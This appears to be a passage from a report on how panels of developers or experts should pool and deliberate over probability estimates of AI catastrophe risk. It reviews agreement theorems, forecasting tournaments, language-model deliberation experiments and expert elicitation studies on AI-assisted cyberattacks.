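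Ideal reasoners can continue by telling each other their revised probabilities. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, showed that this exchange always ends in agreement if each could have observed only finitely many things. But the probability they agree on may differ from the one they would have reached by sharing their evidence. The LessWrong review with the same title gives an example in which two people each roll a fair die in private and estimate the chance that they rolled the same number. Both say 1/6 whatever they rolled, so they agree from the start and learn nothing from each other. If either revealed their roll, the other would know whether the two numbers matched.

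The two developers could also settle on the wrong number. Suppose there are two tests, and a dangerous model fails each one half the time, while a safe model fails each one a tenth of the time. A and B have each seen one failed test, and each thinks the other is equally likely to have seen the same test or a different one. When they share their estimates of 9.3%, both should move to about 12%. That is too high if they saw the same test and far too low if they saw different ones.

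In Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis's model such failures are rare, because exact probabilities can reveal which evidence someone has seen. If one test multiplied the odds by 5 and the other by 5.1, a developer who had seen the first would report 9.26% and a developer who had seen the second would report 9.43%. An ideal reasoner who knew the strength of both tests could tell from the decimals which one a rival had seen. Real developers would both say 9%, and would probably struggle to justify even that much precision.

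Ideal reasoners can also keep learning from each other while their stated estimates stay the same. In *Rational Dialogues*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023) construct a conversation in which two people take turns stating a probability. Each says 25% twice, and then both say 75%. Every repetition of 25% rules out something the speaker might have seen, until the listener can work out the answer. The example is deliberately strange, but it shows that stable answers, which some Delphi facilitators use as a sign to stop, don't prove that participants have nothing left to learn from the exchange.

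*Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner, 2021) shows that ideal reasoners who nearly agree are also close to the estimate they would reach by sharing everything, provided each extra piece of evidence is worth less than the one before. Two tests of the same ability might satisfy this condition. The dice do not, because each roll is useless without the other. Evidence about AI could be like the dice. For example, A might have learned that users can easily strip out a model's safeguards, and B that the model gives accurate instructions for making a pathogen once the safeguards are gone. Neither discovery alone would change the risk estimate much, but together they would change it a great deal.

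Real panels don't meet most of the assumptions behind these theorems, which require the developers to share a starting probability, reason perfectly, believe each other's reports and have a good idea of what the others might have seen. Aumann saw the relevance to Delphi, and wrote that reconciling people's probabilities makes sense if they are implicitly exchanging information, but not if they simply started with different probabilities. If A starts at 0.1% and C at 10% because they hold different general views about AI, their disagreement provides little information about the release. Aumann also suggests that people who respect each other's judgement may still disagree because each suspects the other of systematic bias. A and C are competitors, so each has an obvious reason to suspect the other.

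### Why private evidence often stays private

People in a discussion don't always mention what the others don't know. In 1985 the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of students to choose the best of three candidates for student president. When every member had all the information, most groups chose the candidate with the most good points. In other groups, the researchers divided up that candidate's good points so that each member saw only some of them. The members could have recovered all the information by talking, but most of these groups chose someone else. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, because the best option is visible only when people combine their information.

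The problem could easily arise with risk estimates. Suppose A, B and C all start at 2% and have read the same three reassuring public evaluations, each of which halves the odds of catastrophe. Each has also run one private test with a bad result that multiplies the odds by five. All three developers then estimate about 1.3%, and every pooling formula gives the same figure. With the three public results and all three private ones, the estimate would be about 24%. If the developers spend their meeting on the public evaluations, they will learn nothing that changes their estimates.

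Shared evidence gets more attention partly because more people can bring it up. If each of three members has a 30% chance of mentioning a fact they know, a fact known to all three has a 66% chance of coming up, compared with 30% for a fact known to one. Members who already agree when they arrive may also see little point in a long discussion.

A 2012 meta-analysis of 65 hidden-profile studies, by Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod, found that groups with divided information were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members knew everything. Groups that brought up more of their private information tended to make better decisions, and it made no difference whether they met in person or online. In most of these experiments, groups had to pick an option, so the results don't show how far off a probability estimate would be. Participants also had no reason to withhold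 information. Competing developers might do worse, since some of them would want to keep information from their rivals.

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports an experiment in which teams forecast well, although the paper cites this research as one reason to expect them to forecast badly.

### Teams in the Good Judgment Project

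The Good Judgment Project was one of five university groups in the US intelligence forecasting tournament that also tested IDEA. In the first year, from September 2011 to April 2012, Mellers and colleagues randomly assigned forecasters to work alone, to work alone but see the distribution of other people's forecasts, or to join online teams of up to 25, where they could share news, explain their forecasts and criticise each other's. Forecasters answered questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012, and could revise their answers until a question closed. Payment did not depend on accuracy, but leader boards showed who was doing best.

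The table shows average Brier scores for people who received no training in probability, on questions that stayed open for at least a month. Mellers and colleagues used a version of the score that runs from 0 to 2, so on most questions their scores are double those from the earlier formula.

| First year of the tournament | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
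| Alone, seeing others' forecasts | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| In teams | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.22 |

Across all the questions, team members were significantly more accurate than people who saw only numbers, who were significantly more accurate than people who saw nothing. In this table, the teams had no lead over people who saw numbers in the first week but a large lead by the end. Members may have needed time to find news worth sharing. In the second year, however, untrained team members were already ahead in the first week, scoring 0.38 compared with 0.46 for people working alone. Team members who posted more comments also tended to be more accurate, though the correlation was weak (about 0.2 in both years).

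These scores measure individuals' accuracy, so they don't show whether pooled estimates improved. A person who sees other forecasts can become more accurate by moving towards their average, even if the pooled estimate doesn't change. That could explain all of the improvement from seeing numbers. The teams' further improvement is better evidence that reasons help, but team members had also received extra training in judging evidence, explaining forecasts and giving constructive criticism. The study did not compare the teams' pooled estimates with those of people who had worked alone, and a regulator would need that comparison to choose a method.

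On one question, discussion may have made forecasters too confident that a rare event would not happen. In September 2011 the project asked whether a confrontation involving government forces would kill a civilian in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20% and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. In December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, and the question resolved as yes. Trained teams averaged 1.44 on this question, equivalent to holding a forecast at about 15%. Untrained people working alone did better, averaging 1.31, equivalent to about 19%. A single surprise is weak evidence, and lowering the estimate each week may have been reasonable. The result is still relevant because this question is closer to a catastrophe estimate than most of the others were.

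### Information or less noise

Teams might become more accurate because their members learn something or because they make fewer random mistakes. In *Bias, Information, Noise*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) reanalysed the project's data to separate these effects from each other and from bias, a general tendency to give probabilities that are too high or too low. Information is the part of a forecast's variation that tracks what will happen, as when A gives higher estimates for releases that really are more dangerous. Noise is the part that doesn't, as when A would say 1% on Monday and 4% on Friday with the same evidence.

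As a rule of thumb, Satopää, whom Commoncog quotes, attributes about half of the project's improvement in accuracy to noise reduction. The project's three interventions were training in probability, working in teams, and putting the best forecasters together. The researchers designed all three to reduce bias, but only working in teams did so. It also reduced noise and increased information. According to Entropic Thoughts' *Forecasting Accuracy*, a summary of the analysis, teams gained information mainly in the short term and reduced bias in the long term, while the reduction in noise was large throughout.

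This weakens the case for discussion, because averaging also reduces noise. In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (2021), the same researchers found that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise. If working in a team makes members' forecasts less noisy, averaging would have achieved part of that benefit anyway. But discussion can also give A and B the result of C's test, which averaging can't do. The analysis suggests that teams do gain some information, but less than their better scores would suggest.

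Some researchers doubt that the teams improved people's forecasting ability. Hauenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting*, point to other differences between the groups. Participants chose which questions to answer and when, so a forecaster could score well by choosing easy questions and answering them late. When the researchers controlled for such differences, the effects of teams and training on ability mostly shrank or disappeared, and some reversed. In reply, the Mack Institute's *Adversarial Collaboration on the Forecaster Benefits of Teams and Training* argues that choosing questions and timing well is part of being a good forecaster, and proposes a joint study with the critics to resolve the disagreement.

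Mellers and colleagues had already adjusted for the difficulty of each question, and they still found a benefit from teams after controlling for how early and how often people forecast. The disagreement is partly about what counts as skill. The critics' definition is more useful for the three developers, who would all answer one assigned question by the same deadline and so would not benefit from being good at choosing questions.

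How well a team works together also seems to matter. *What Makes Foreign Policy Teams Tick* analysed conversations among teams of forecasters and found that more cooperative teams did better, as did teams that reasoned explicitly in probabilities. Good forecasters may simply be more cooperative, but if cooperation itself helps, a panel of rivals may benefit less from discussion.

### Experiments with language models

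In studies of people, researchers rarely know exactly what each person has read. In experiments with language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, they can give each model different documents, pass on numerical estimates with or without reasons, and form a group from identical copies of one model.

Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, used 202 questions from an AI forecasting tournament. Groups of three models first made separate forecasts, then read each other's forecasts and reasoning and revised their own. Some groups contained GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and others contained three copies of one of them. In some groups all members had the same background information, and in others each had a different part of it. Schneider and Schramm scored each group's median forecast by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given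 to the actual outcome. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% scores 0.69.

| Group | Before exchange | After exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Different models, same information | 0.501 | 0.481 |
| Different models, divided information | 0.475 | 0.453 |
| Copies, same information | 0.525 | 0.545 |
| Copies, divided information | 0.517 | 0.525 |

The different models improved by about 4%, but only the result with shared information was statistically significant. The copies got slightly worse, though this could be chance. The copies also had a second attempt, so a second attempt alone doesn't explain why the different models improved.

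The experiment could not show whether discussion spreads private evidence, because the evidence was of little use. Models that received the background information did not forecast statistically significantly better than models that received none. The different models must therefore have gained from something else, perhaps from having learned different things in training or from catching each other's mistakes in reasoning. A and B could benefit in the same way even if they had read the same tests.

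Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, divided up the evidence more systematically. They took 375 yes-or-no questions from a prediction market and collected up to 30 documents on each. Three copies of a small model all received the more relevant half of the documents, and each copy also got its own share of the rest. The copies made forecasts, read each other's reasons and forecast again. The pooled forecasts had these Brier scores:

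| Procedure | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Divided evidence, no exchange | 0.206 |
| Divided evidence, numbers only | 0.211 |
| Divided evidence, numbers and reasons | 0.178 |
| Divided evidence, numbers and reasons, extra round | 0.196 |
| All evidence to every copy, numbers and reasons | 0.193 |

Exchanging reasons helped, while exchanging numbers did not. This matches the example of the two developers, who can find out whether their evidence overlaps only by exchanging reasons. It also fits the 1996 Delphi experiment, in which people who saw reasons made better revisions. Unlike in Schneider and Schramm's study, copies of one model gained from discussion here, presumably because they had different, useful information to exchange.

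Copies with all the evidence did worse than copies that each had part of it, which is odd because an ideal reasoner would never do worse by reading more documents. The models evidently overlooked important facts among many documents, and a copy with fewer documents was more likely to notice them. In one example, the question was whether buyers would commit between $1.8 billion and $2 billion to a cryptocurrency sale. Two copies had read about record demand and estimated the probability at 97% and 93%. The third had a page from the seller's platform that put commitments at $276 million, and it estimated 1%. After the other two read its reasons, all three gave 1%.

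Discussion should work this way when one member has decisive evidence, but the same procedure could also fail badly. On whether Israel would strike Iran by 30 November, all three copies started at 98%, citing different reports of the same strikes in June. After reading each other's reasons, they raised their estimates to at least 99.5%, but the answer was no. They had apparently treated several accounts of one event as separate confirmation. If A and B made this mistake about a single public test, they would move from 9.3% towards 34% without new evidence to justify it.

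The size of the benefit is uncertain. When Li and colleagues repeated the experiment three times, the average score was 0.189 with reasons and 0.208 without an exchange. The difference still favours sharing reasons, but 0.189 is much closer to the 0.193 that copies with all the evidence scored in a single run. At least one document, a prediction-market page that a copy cited in an example about another cryptocurrency sale, already showed the outcome. Sharing reasons may sometimes have spread leaked answers, which would exaggerate its value for real forecasts.

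The pooling formula also contributed to the result. It gives more weight to forecasts further from 50%, on the theory that a copy with stronger evidence will be more extreme. With equal weights, the score after discussion was 0.196. The formula would combine the developers' estimates of 1%, 3% and 20% into about 2.4%, because it treats A's 1% as the best-informed estimate, which would be a dangerous assumption for rare catastrophes.

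In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) adapted an approach that Navajas had used with human groups, including those in Buenos Aires. Three small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google answered questions separately, then talked in a simulated chatroom until they agreed. The models estimated the number of disks in a jar, judged 100 submissions to a machine-learning conference, looked for sabotage in records of an AI agent's work, and forecast 44 results at the 2026 football World Cup.

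In all four tasks, the agreed answers were more accurate than the average of the same models' first answers. In the World Cup task, discussion improved the combined forecast for 31 of the 44 events and made it about as accurate as a prediction market. The models had no access to the news, so they cannot have gained by sharing new evidence. In the disk task, seeing each other's numbers helped the models, but discussion helped them more. The researchers also tested groups of copies of the same model on the disks and the conference papers, and found no benefit from discussion in either task.

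One model working alone often beat the group. Google's model beat it on the disks and the World Cup, and Anthropic's beat it on the conference papers. But nobody could have picked the best model in advance, since Google's was the least accurate at spotting sabotage. A regulator choosing among A, B and C would have the same difficulty.

After the discussion, the models could give a new private answer, as people do in IDEA. With the disks, the private answers were at least as accurate as the agreed ones in every picture. But in the sabotage task, 417 of 447 private ratings were identical to the group's agreed rating. A private second round therefore protects independent judgement only if participants are willing to use it, and models may be less willing than people. Participants in the reef study, for example, changed few of their answers.

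### How far the results apply to people

The experiments with models show that reasons can carry information missing from numerical estimates, and that a group gains more from exchanging reasons when its members know or notice different things. They are weaker evidence of how much people would gain, because the models had no reputations to protect and no stake in the answer, and were instructed to consider what the others had written. A developer's representative might skim a rival's argument, or understand it and still refuse to revise their own estimate.

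The results for copies of a model are also hard to apply to people. Three colleagues who have read the same internal tests may think alike, but they differ in memory, training and temperament far more than three copies do. A panel of people from one company could therefore gain something from discussion even though the copies gained nothing.

The most important difference is that Li and colleagues required every copy to write down its reasons, so evidence known to only one copy had a good chance of reaching the others. In the hidden-profile experiments, people chose what to mention and often left out what the group most needed to hear. A facilitator could follow Li and colleagues by asking each developer to list, before any discussion, the tests behind its estimate and which of them the others have not seen. Competitors may be unwilling to disclose everything, but for A and B, even the names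 of the tests would show whether they had counted the same result twice.

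## How estimates converge without new evidence

Developers' estimates usually move closer together even when they see only each other's numbers, without any tests or reasons. Convergence means that the spread of estimates falls between rounds, whether or not accuracy improves. Because anyone can check for convergence by comparing the two rounds, but checking accuracy requires knowing the true answer, people can easily mistake agreement for a sign that the group has got closer to the truth.

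### Moving halfway to the mean

Suppose a facilitator tells developers A, B and C that the mean of their estimates is 8%, and each moves halfway towards it.

| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 4.5% |
| B | 3% | 5.5% |
| C | 20% | 14% |
| Range (points) | 19 | 9.5 |
| Mean | 8% | 8% |
| Median | 3% | 5.5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 4.1% | 7.1% |

The range halves, although nobody has learned anything about the model. The mean stays the same because C's estimate falls by six points and A's and B's rise by a combined six. The other two pooled estimates rise because A and B have moved toward C's 20%. A regulator who pools by the median and tolerates risks up to 5% would allow the release after the first round and block it after the second.

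The result also depends on which number the facilitator sends out. If the developers move halfway towards the median of 3% instead, they end up at 2%, 3% and 11.5%. The median stays at 3%, but the mean falls from 8% to 5.5%.

A facilitator can steer a group by choosing which estimates its members see. Jayles, Sire and Kurvers (2021), in *Crowd control*, asked 216 students to estimate large quantities before and after seeing some of their group's answers. People tend to underestimate such quantities, so in one version the researchers showed them answers slightly above the group's median. Groups improved most in that version. This method works only if the facilitator knows which way people err, and nobody knows whether people overestimate or underestimate the risk of AI catastrophes.

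Listing all three estimates would give the facilitator less power. In a similar experiment, people revised their estimates more when they saw an average than when they saw the separate answers that made it up, though accuracy improved about as much either way (Jayles, Sire and Kurvers, 2021, *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence*).

Convergence can also make each developer look more accurate on average. If the true risk is 15%, the halfway move cuts the developers' average squared error from 122 to 67 (in squared percentage points), but their mean is still seven points too low. This follows from the identity behind the mean's guaranteed advantage in Brier scores:

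squared error of the mean = average squared error of the estimates − variance of the estimates

If the mean of the estimates stays the same and their variance falls, the average squared error of the individual estimates falls by the same amount, whatever the true risk is.

### Repeated averaging

In 1974 the statistician Morris DeGroot described a simple model of how a group reaches agreement. In each round, everyone replaces their estimate with a weighted average of all the current estimates, using the same weights each time. In the halfway move, each developer gives a weight of two-thirds to its own estimate and one-sixth to each of the others. The gaps between the estimates then halve every round, and after five rounds the estimates are 7.8%, 7.8% and 8.4%.

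People who move less have more influence on the final number. Suppose A moves only a quarter of the way to the mean in each round, while B and C still move halfway. Because A moves half as far, its influence weight is twice as large as each of theirs, so A has one-half and B and C have a quarter each. They converge on

0.5 × 1% + 0.25 × 3% + 0.25 × 20% = 6.25%

If A never changes its estimate, B and C gradually come down to A's 1%. A then determines the group's estimate as completely as a dominant speaker could in a meeting, without offering any argument.

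### Counting the same opinion twice

People who average repeatedly, as in DeGroot's model, mistakenly treat each number they hear as new information, even when it contains opinions they have already counted. DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003) call this failure to allow for repetition "persuasion bias" in *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*.

Suppose developers A, B and C start with risk estimates of 1%, 3% and 20%. B and C each talk to A but not to each other, and in each round everyone takes a plain average of the estimates they can see, including their own. In the first round, A moves to 8%, B to 2% and C to 10.5%. In the second, B averages its 2% with A's 8% and gets 5%. This counts the original 1% and 3% twice, because both are already included in B's 2% and A's 8%. The only new information for B is C's 20%. If B knew how A had calculated its 8%, it could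 have worked out C's estimate (3 × 8 − 1 − 3 = 20) and moved straight to 8%.

If the three continue, they converge on 7%. A has three-sevenths of the influence because both others listen to A, while B and C have two-sevenths each. With C in the middle instead, the same estimates would converge on 9.7%. DeMarzo and colleagues show that under persuasion bias, a person's influence depends on how well connected they are as well as how accurate.

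A facilitator who sends every estimate to everyone puts the developers on an equal footing, but they can still count the same opinion twice. After the halfway move, C's original estimate accounts for 3.3 percentage points of A's 4.5% estimate. If B treats A's increase as separate evidence that the risk is high, B counts C's opinion again.

### The break-even condition

As the IDEA example showed, discussion has to make individual estimates accurate enough to compensate for errors that become more alike. The earlier formula for the error variance of a mean gives the general condition. Let v₁ and r₁ be the individual error variance and the error correlation in the first round, and v₂ and r₂ the same quantities in the second. With n estimators, the mean improves only if

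v₂(1 + (n − 1)r₂) / n < v₁(1 + (n − 1)r₁) / n

which is the same as

v₂ / v₁ < (1 + (n − 1)r₁) / (1 + (n − 1)r₂)

If the correlation among three estimators rises from 0.3 to 0.7, the right-hand side is 1.6 / 2.4, or two-thirds, so the individual error variance must fall by more than a third for the exchange to be worthwhile.

If the errors of A, B and C start with a correlation of 0.3, moving each estimate halfway to the mean cuts the individual error variance by 35% and raises the correlation to 0.73. The effects of these changes on the mean's error cancel out because the mean has not moved. To improve the mean, discussion has to reduce individual errors by more than convergence alone would. The required reduction is smaller when discussion makes errors only slightly more alike, as researchers found it did with IDEA.

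The condition leaves out any bias that spreads through the discussion, as when a bug in C's test misled all three developers.

### Experiments with general-knowledge questions

*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) reports the best-known experiment on convergence. The researchers asked 144 students in Zurich six questions about Switzerland, such as how many murders the authorities registered in 2006. The students sat in separate cubicles, in 12 groups of 12. They answered each question five times and earned money whenever an answer was close to the truth. Between answers, they saw no one else's answers on two of the questions, their group's mean on another two, and every group member's answers on the last two.

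When students saw others' answers, their own answers converged strongly, but their groups' combined estimates did not become significantly more accurate. Lorenz and colleagues combined the answers with the geometric mean because a few enormous guesses inflated the ordinary mean. For Switzerland's population density, which was 184 people per square kilometre, the ordinary mean was 2,644 and the geometric mean was 132.

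Groups that saw the ordinary mean did improve slightly, but Lorenz and colleagues suspect this was a coincidence. Most answers were too low and the mean was too high, so seeing the mean happened to pull people toward the correct answer. The same pull toward the mean raises the median of A, B and C from 3% to 5.5%, which would be an improvement only if the true risk is above about 4%.

Madirolas and de Polavieja (2015), in *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence*, reanalysed the data and found that the students moved roughly halfway towards the group's answer, giving it an average weight of 0.53 on a logarithmic scale. The weight varied widely, as some students ignored the group and others adopted its answer almost completely. When students saw no other answers, the distribution of their estimates did not change significantly.

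Students who ignored the group were sometimes much more accurate. One question asked for the length of the border between Switzerland and Italy, which is 734 km. The whole crowd's geometric mean was 302 km, while students who resisted influence averaged about 714 km. Madirolas and de Polavieja propose using only the resisters' estimates. Six questions put to one set of students are weak evidence for such a rule, and a developer may have commercial reasons to resist influence.

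Other researchers doubted the finding that seeing others' estimates doesn't help. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2014) calls the Zurich result surprising, because earlier work on Delphi had found that feedback improved accuracy. Simon Farrell reanalysed the data in 2011 and found that individual students had become more accurate, but the identity above shows that this had to happen if their estimates converged and the group's error stayed the same. Becker's dissertation, *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (2018), argues that the experiment was too small to detect an improvement in the groups' estimates.

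Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, ran a larger test with 1,360 people online, in groups of 40. Participants estimated quantities from pictures, such as the number of sweets in a jar or the percentage of a crowd wearing hats. In 13 groups, each person saw the average answer of four others and could revise twice. Eight control groups revised twice without seeing anyone else's answers. The table gives the averages, measured in standard deviations of people's first answers to each question.

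| | First answers | Final answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Saw others' averages** | | |
| Spread of answers | 0.96 | 0.55 |
| Individual error | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| Error of the group's mean | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| **Revised alone** | | |
| Spread of answers | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Individual error | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Error of the group's mean | 0.69 | 0.68 |

The group's mean became more accurate in 12 of the 13 groups whose members saw other answers, though the average gain was only about a tenth. Most of the gain came from questions about percentages, where it was roughly three times as large as on questions that asked for a count. This is mildly encouraging for risk estimates, which are also percentages.

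The means improved because more accurate people revised their estimates less and so had more influence, as in Dalkey's groups. This pattern held even among people whose answers were equally far from the average they saw, although the correlation was modest (0.25). Accuracy on one question barely predicted accuracy on another, so the people who revised less apparently had some sense of which questions they had judged well, rather than being better estimators in general.

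This mechanism can improve a group's estimate without anyone giving a reason, but it requires the group's structure to give members fairly equal influence. In another 13 groups, one randomly chosen person saw the average of everyone else's answers, while the others saw only that person's answer. The error of the group's mean fell by 43% when that person's first answer pulled the mean towards the truth, and rose by 20% when it pulled the mean away.

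In both experiments, estimates converged strongly but the accuracy of the combined estimate changed much less, so their results differ less than their conclusions suggest. The type of question also matters. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* reports that in a version of Delphi, groups easily went wrong on questions with a compelling wrong answer, even when people could have worked out the right one by logic. A reassuring public evaluation that missed a serious danger could mislead developers in the same way.

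### Earnings forecasts with and without sight of others

Estimize is a website whose users forecast companies' quarterly earnings. In *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, Da and Huang (2019) examined 38,115 of these forecasts, covering 2,147 earnings announcements. About a third of the users studied were financial professionals, and many of the rest were students or worked in relevant industries. The site's records showed whether each user had looked at a page with the company's past earnings and other users' forecasts before making their own.

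Da and Huang divided the forecasts for each announcement into those made after looking at the page and those made without looking. Individual forecasts made after looking had the smaller average error 54% of the time, but the mean of the forecasts made without looking was more accurate 59% of the time. The forecasts made after looking were more alike, so averaging them removed less of the error.

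Users who look may also differ from those who don't, for example because they know less about the company. Da and Huang therefore ran an experiment with Estimize in 2015 that hid the information from randomly selected users until they had made a forecast. These users could then see the page and revise. In a pilot with 13 stocks, the mean of the blind forecasts was more accurate than the mean of the revised ones for ten stocks, less accurate for two and equally accurate for one. That November, Estimize began hiding the current consensus from all forecasters, and its combined forecasts became more accurate over the following year.

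A simple model explains how better individual forecasts can produce a worse average. Suppose each person has a private number and can also see one public number, and all these numbers have independent errors with variance v. Someone who averages the two has an error variance of v/2, which is half of what it would be without the public number. But the public number's error is now in everyone's forecast, and averaging can't remove it. With n people, the variance of the mean is

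v/4 + v/(4n)

compared with v/n if everyone had used only their private number. With 16 people, about the average for an announcement on Estimize, the variance is 0.27v instead of 0.06v. With three people, it is v/3 either way.

The results from Estimize are therefore a strong argument for blind estimates in large groups and a weaker one for a panel of three developers. The page also didn't explain anyone's forecast, so we can't tell from the study what an exchange of reasons would have achieved. Estimize does resemble a panel of developers in that its users had different knowledge to contribute. For instance, a user who has spoken to a company's customers may know something that other forecasters don't, and the group loses that information if the user follows the crowd. Da and Huang suggest that overconfident users can improve the mean by relying on their own information.

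Errors in the early forecasts were more likely to persist to the end when more of the late forecasters had looked at the page. Users also followed popular forecasters, who were no more accurate than the rest. Sealed estimates with a common deadline would prevent both problems.

### Why a narrow final spread misleads

A regulator might treat the developers' highest and lowest estimates as rough limits on the true risk. The first-round range, 1% to 20%, would contain a true risk of 3% or 15%. After the halfway move, the range is 4.5% to 14%, which would exclude both values.

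A statistical margin of error would also be misleading. The standard error of the mean, which is the standard deviation of the estimates divided by the square root of their number, falls from six percentage points in the first round to three in the second. The 8% mean therefore appears twice as precise although nobody has provided new evidence, which is the false precision Sackman warned about.

In the general-knowledge experiments too, estimates converged without a matching gain in accuracy. Lorenz and colleagues sorted each group's estimates and counted how many, starting from the middle, it took to enclose the true answer. After students had seen other answers, it took about one more estimate on each side, so the truth had moved towards the edge of the range. In the groups that Becker and colleagues studied, the error of the mean fell from 0.70 to 0.62, while the standard deviation of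 the answers fell from 0.96 to 0.55, so the error began smaller than the standard deviation and ended larger.

The Zurich students also became more confident after seeing other answers, as IDEA's participants did in the forecasting tournament. Asking the developers how sure they are would therefore not reveal that their estimates had converged without new evidence, which is another reason to show a regulator both rounds of estimates.

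### Telling learning from conformity

A control group that revises its estimates without seeing other people's answers shows how much people improve just by thinking again. In the experiment by Becker and colleagues, individual errors fell by 3% in the control groups and by 23% in the groups that saw other answers, so most of the improvement came from seeing those answers. But the comparison can't show whether people learned something or merely conformed, since both require seeing what others answered.

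To tell whether sharing reasons improves estimates more than sharing numbers alone, researchers need a comparison group that sees only the numbers. If people who also see reasons improve more, the reasons probably contained useful information. The experiment that divided documents among copies of a language model included this comparison, and only the copies that exchanged reasons improved. Three developers are too few to form separate groups, but each could nominate several people. One team would revise alone, one would see only numbers, and one would see both numbers and reasons. With so few people, only a large difference between the teams would be informative.

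Facilitators can also ask for a reason with every change. Suppose A goes from 1% to 4.5% and says this is partly because of C's failed test and partly because both rivals' estimates were higher. The facilitator could ask what A's estimate would be based on the test alone, and A might say 3%. People don't always know why they changed their minds, and some will invent a respectable reason for moving toward the group. A log is more useful if each entry names a specific fact or argument and who supplied it, so that someone else can judge whether it justifies the change.

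A weighted average always lies between the lowest and highest of the original estimates. If A and B both start at 9.3% and finish at 34%, they must therefore have done something other than average. They may have discovered that they ran separate tests or counted one public test twice, and which of these happened should be clear from the log. Changes within the range are harder to interpret. Becker and colleagues found that 83.5% of first revisions lay between a person's own answer and the average they had seen, but a developer who learned something could easily end up there too.

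Scoring both the individual and the pooled estimates from each round shows whether the exchange improved accuracy. If only the individual scores improve, convergence alone may explain the improvement. Nobody can score the estimates for the release itself in time, but the facilitator could add related questions that can be answered sooner, such as whether outside testers will get past a model's safeguards within a month. After several dozen of these, the organisers would have some idea whether this panel's second-round estimates are better than its first. But developers may share their reasons more freely on practice questions than on a release that could make one of them a great deal of money.

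## What panels on AI risk have found

Since 2022, researchers have applied several of these methods to AI risk. Most panelists were independent specialists, and few worked for leading AI developers. The results show what happens to estimates of harm from AI when nobody can look up the answer.

### Two groups that moved apart

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, used the IDEA protocol to ask cybersecurity specialists how likely a criminal group would be to succeed in creating malware with a language model's help. The researchers defined the model's capability by the hardest task it could solve in Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges. The five tasks they chose had taken the fastest human team between seven minutes and five and a half hours. They told the specialists that the group's chance of success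 without AI was 25%, a figure from professional forecasters.

Nine people joined a two-hour online workshop in two groups. For each task, they had seven and a half minutes to read the material and enter an estimate, five minutes to discuss it, and two and a half minutes to revise. Two people left after the first hour, and the researchers excluded two others who had misread the question. The table gives each group's average, calculated from the individual answers the researchers published.

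| Fastest human solution | Group 1, before | Group 1, after | Group 2, before | Group 2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 30.0% | 28.3% | 41.8% | 27.0% |
| 42 minutes | 43.0% | 41.5% | 27.4% | 27.7% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 40.0% | 39.0% | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 51.7% | 58.3% | 33.5% | 33.0% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 70.0% | 71.7% | 37.5% | 38.0% |

On the two hardest tasks, discussion brought estimates closer together within each group but moved the groups further apart, as in the Buenos Aires experiment. On the four-hour task, Group 1's estimates ranged from 40% to 60% before discussion and from 55% to 60% after. Both remaining members of Group 2 settled on 33%. The gap between the groups' averages grew from 18 to 25 percentage points.

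Group 1 reasoned that many criminals lack technical skill, so a model that could solve hard problems would help them a great deal. Group 2 thought that the challenges were isolated puzzles, whereas making real malware means handling many connected problems at once. Everyone had read the same task descriptions, but the groups disagreed about what success on such a test implies for the real world, as A and C might after reading the same public evaluation.

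Discussion may have helped to create this split. Before any discussion, the two groups' estimates were similar, apart from one person in Group 2 who said 75% and then came down to 30%. From the second task on, even the estimates made before discussing a task came after discussions of earlier tasks. One member of Group 2 wrote, before discussing the last task, that the group had persuaded them to think less about how hard a task was and more about whether it resembled a real network. But the harder tasks might also have exposed a disagreement that existed from the start.

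Pooling the estimates doesn't resolve the disagreement between the groups. On the hardest task, the mean of the five final estimates is 58%, which is 12 points from the nearest individual answer. The median is 70%, but only because three of the five people were in Group 1. Bringing the groups together at the end would have shown whether either could persuade the other.

Nobody can check these answers, because they describe a hypothetical group using a hypothetical model. Murray and colleagues recommend measuring the effect more directly with uplift studies, which compare how well people do with and without AI.

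### From one step to a whole attack

Creating malware is only one step in an attack. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine types of attack from start to finish. Each model calculates an expected annual loss by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage a successful attempt does.

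Nine cybersecurity experts supplied the estimates for one of these models, which covers ransomware attacks on smaller companies. Each had to estimate ten factors at five levels of AI capability, with a range and a reason for each of the 50 estimates. They followed the IDEA protocol and held an online meeting led by superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments.

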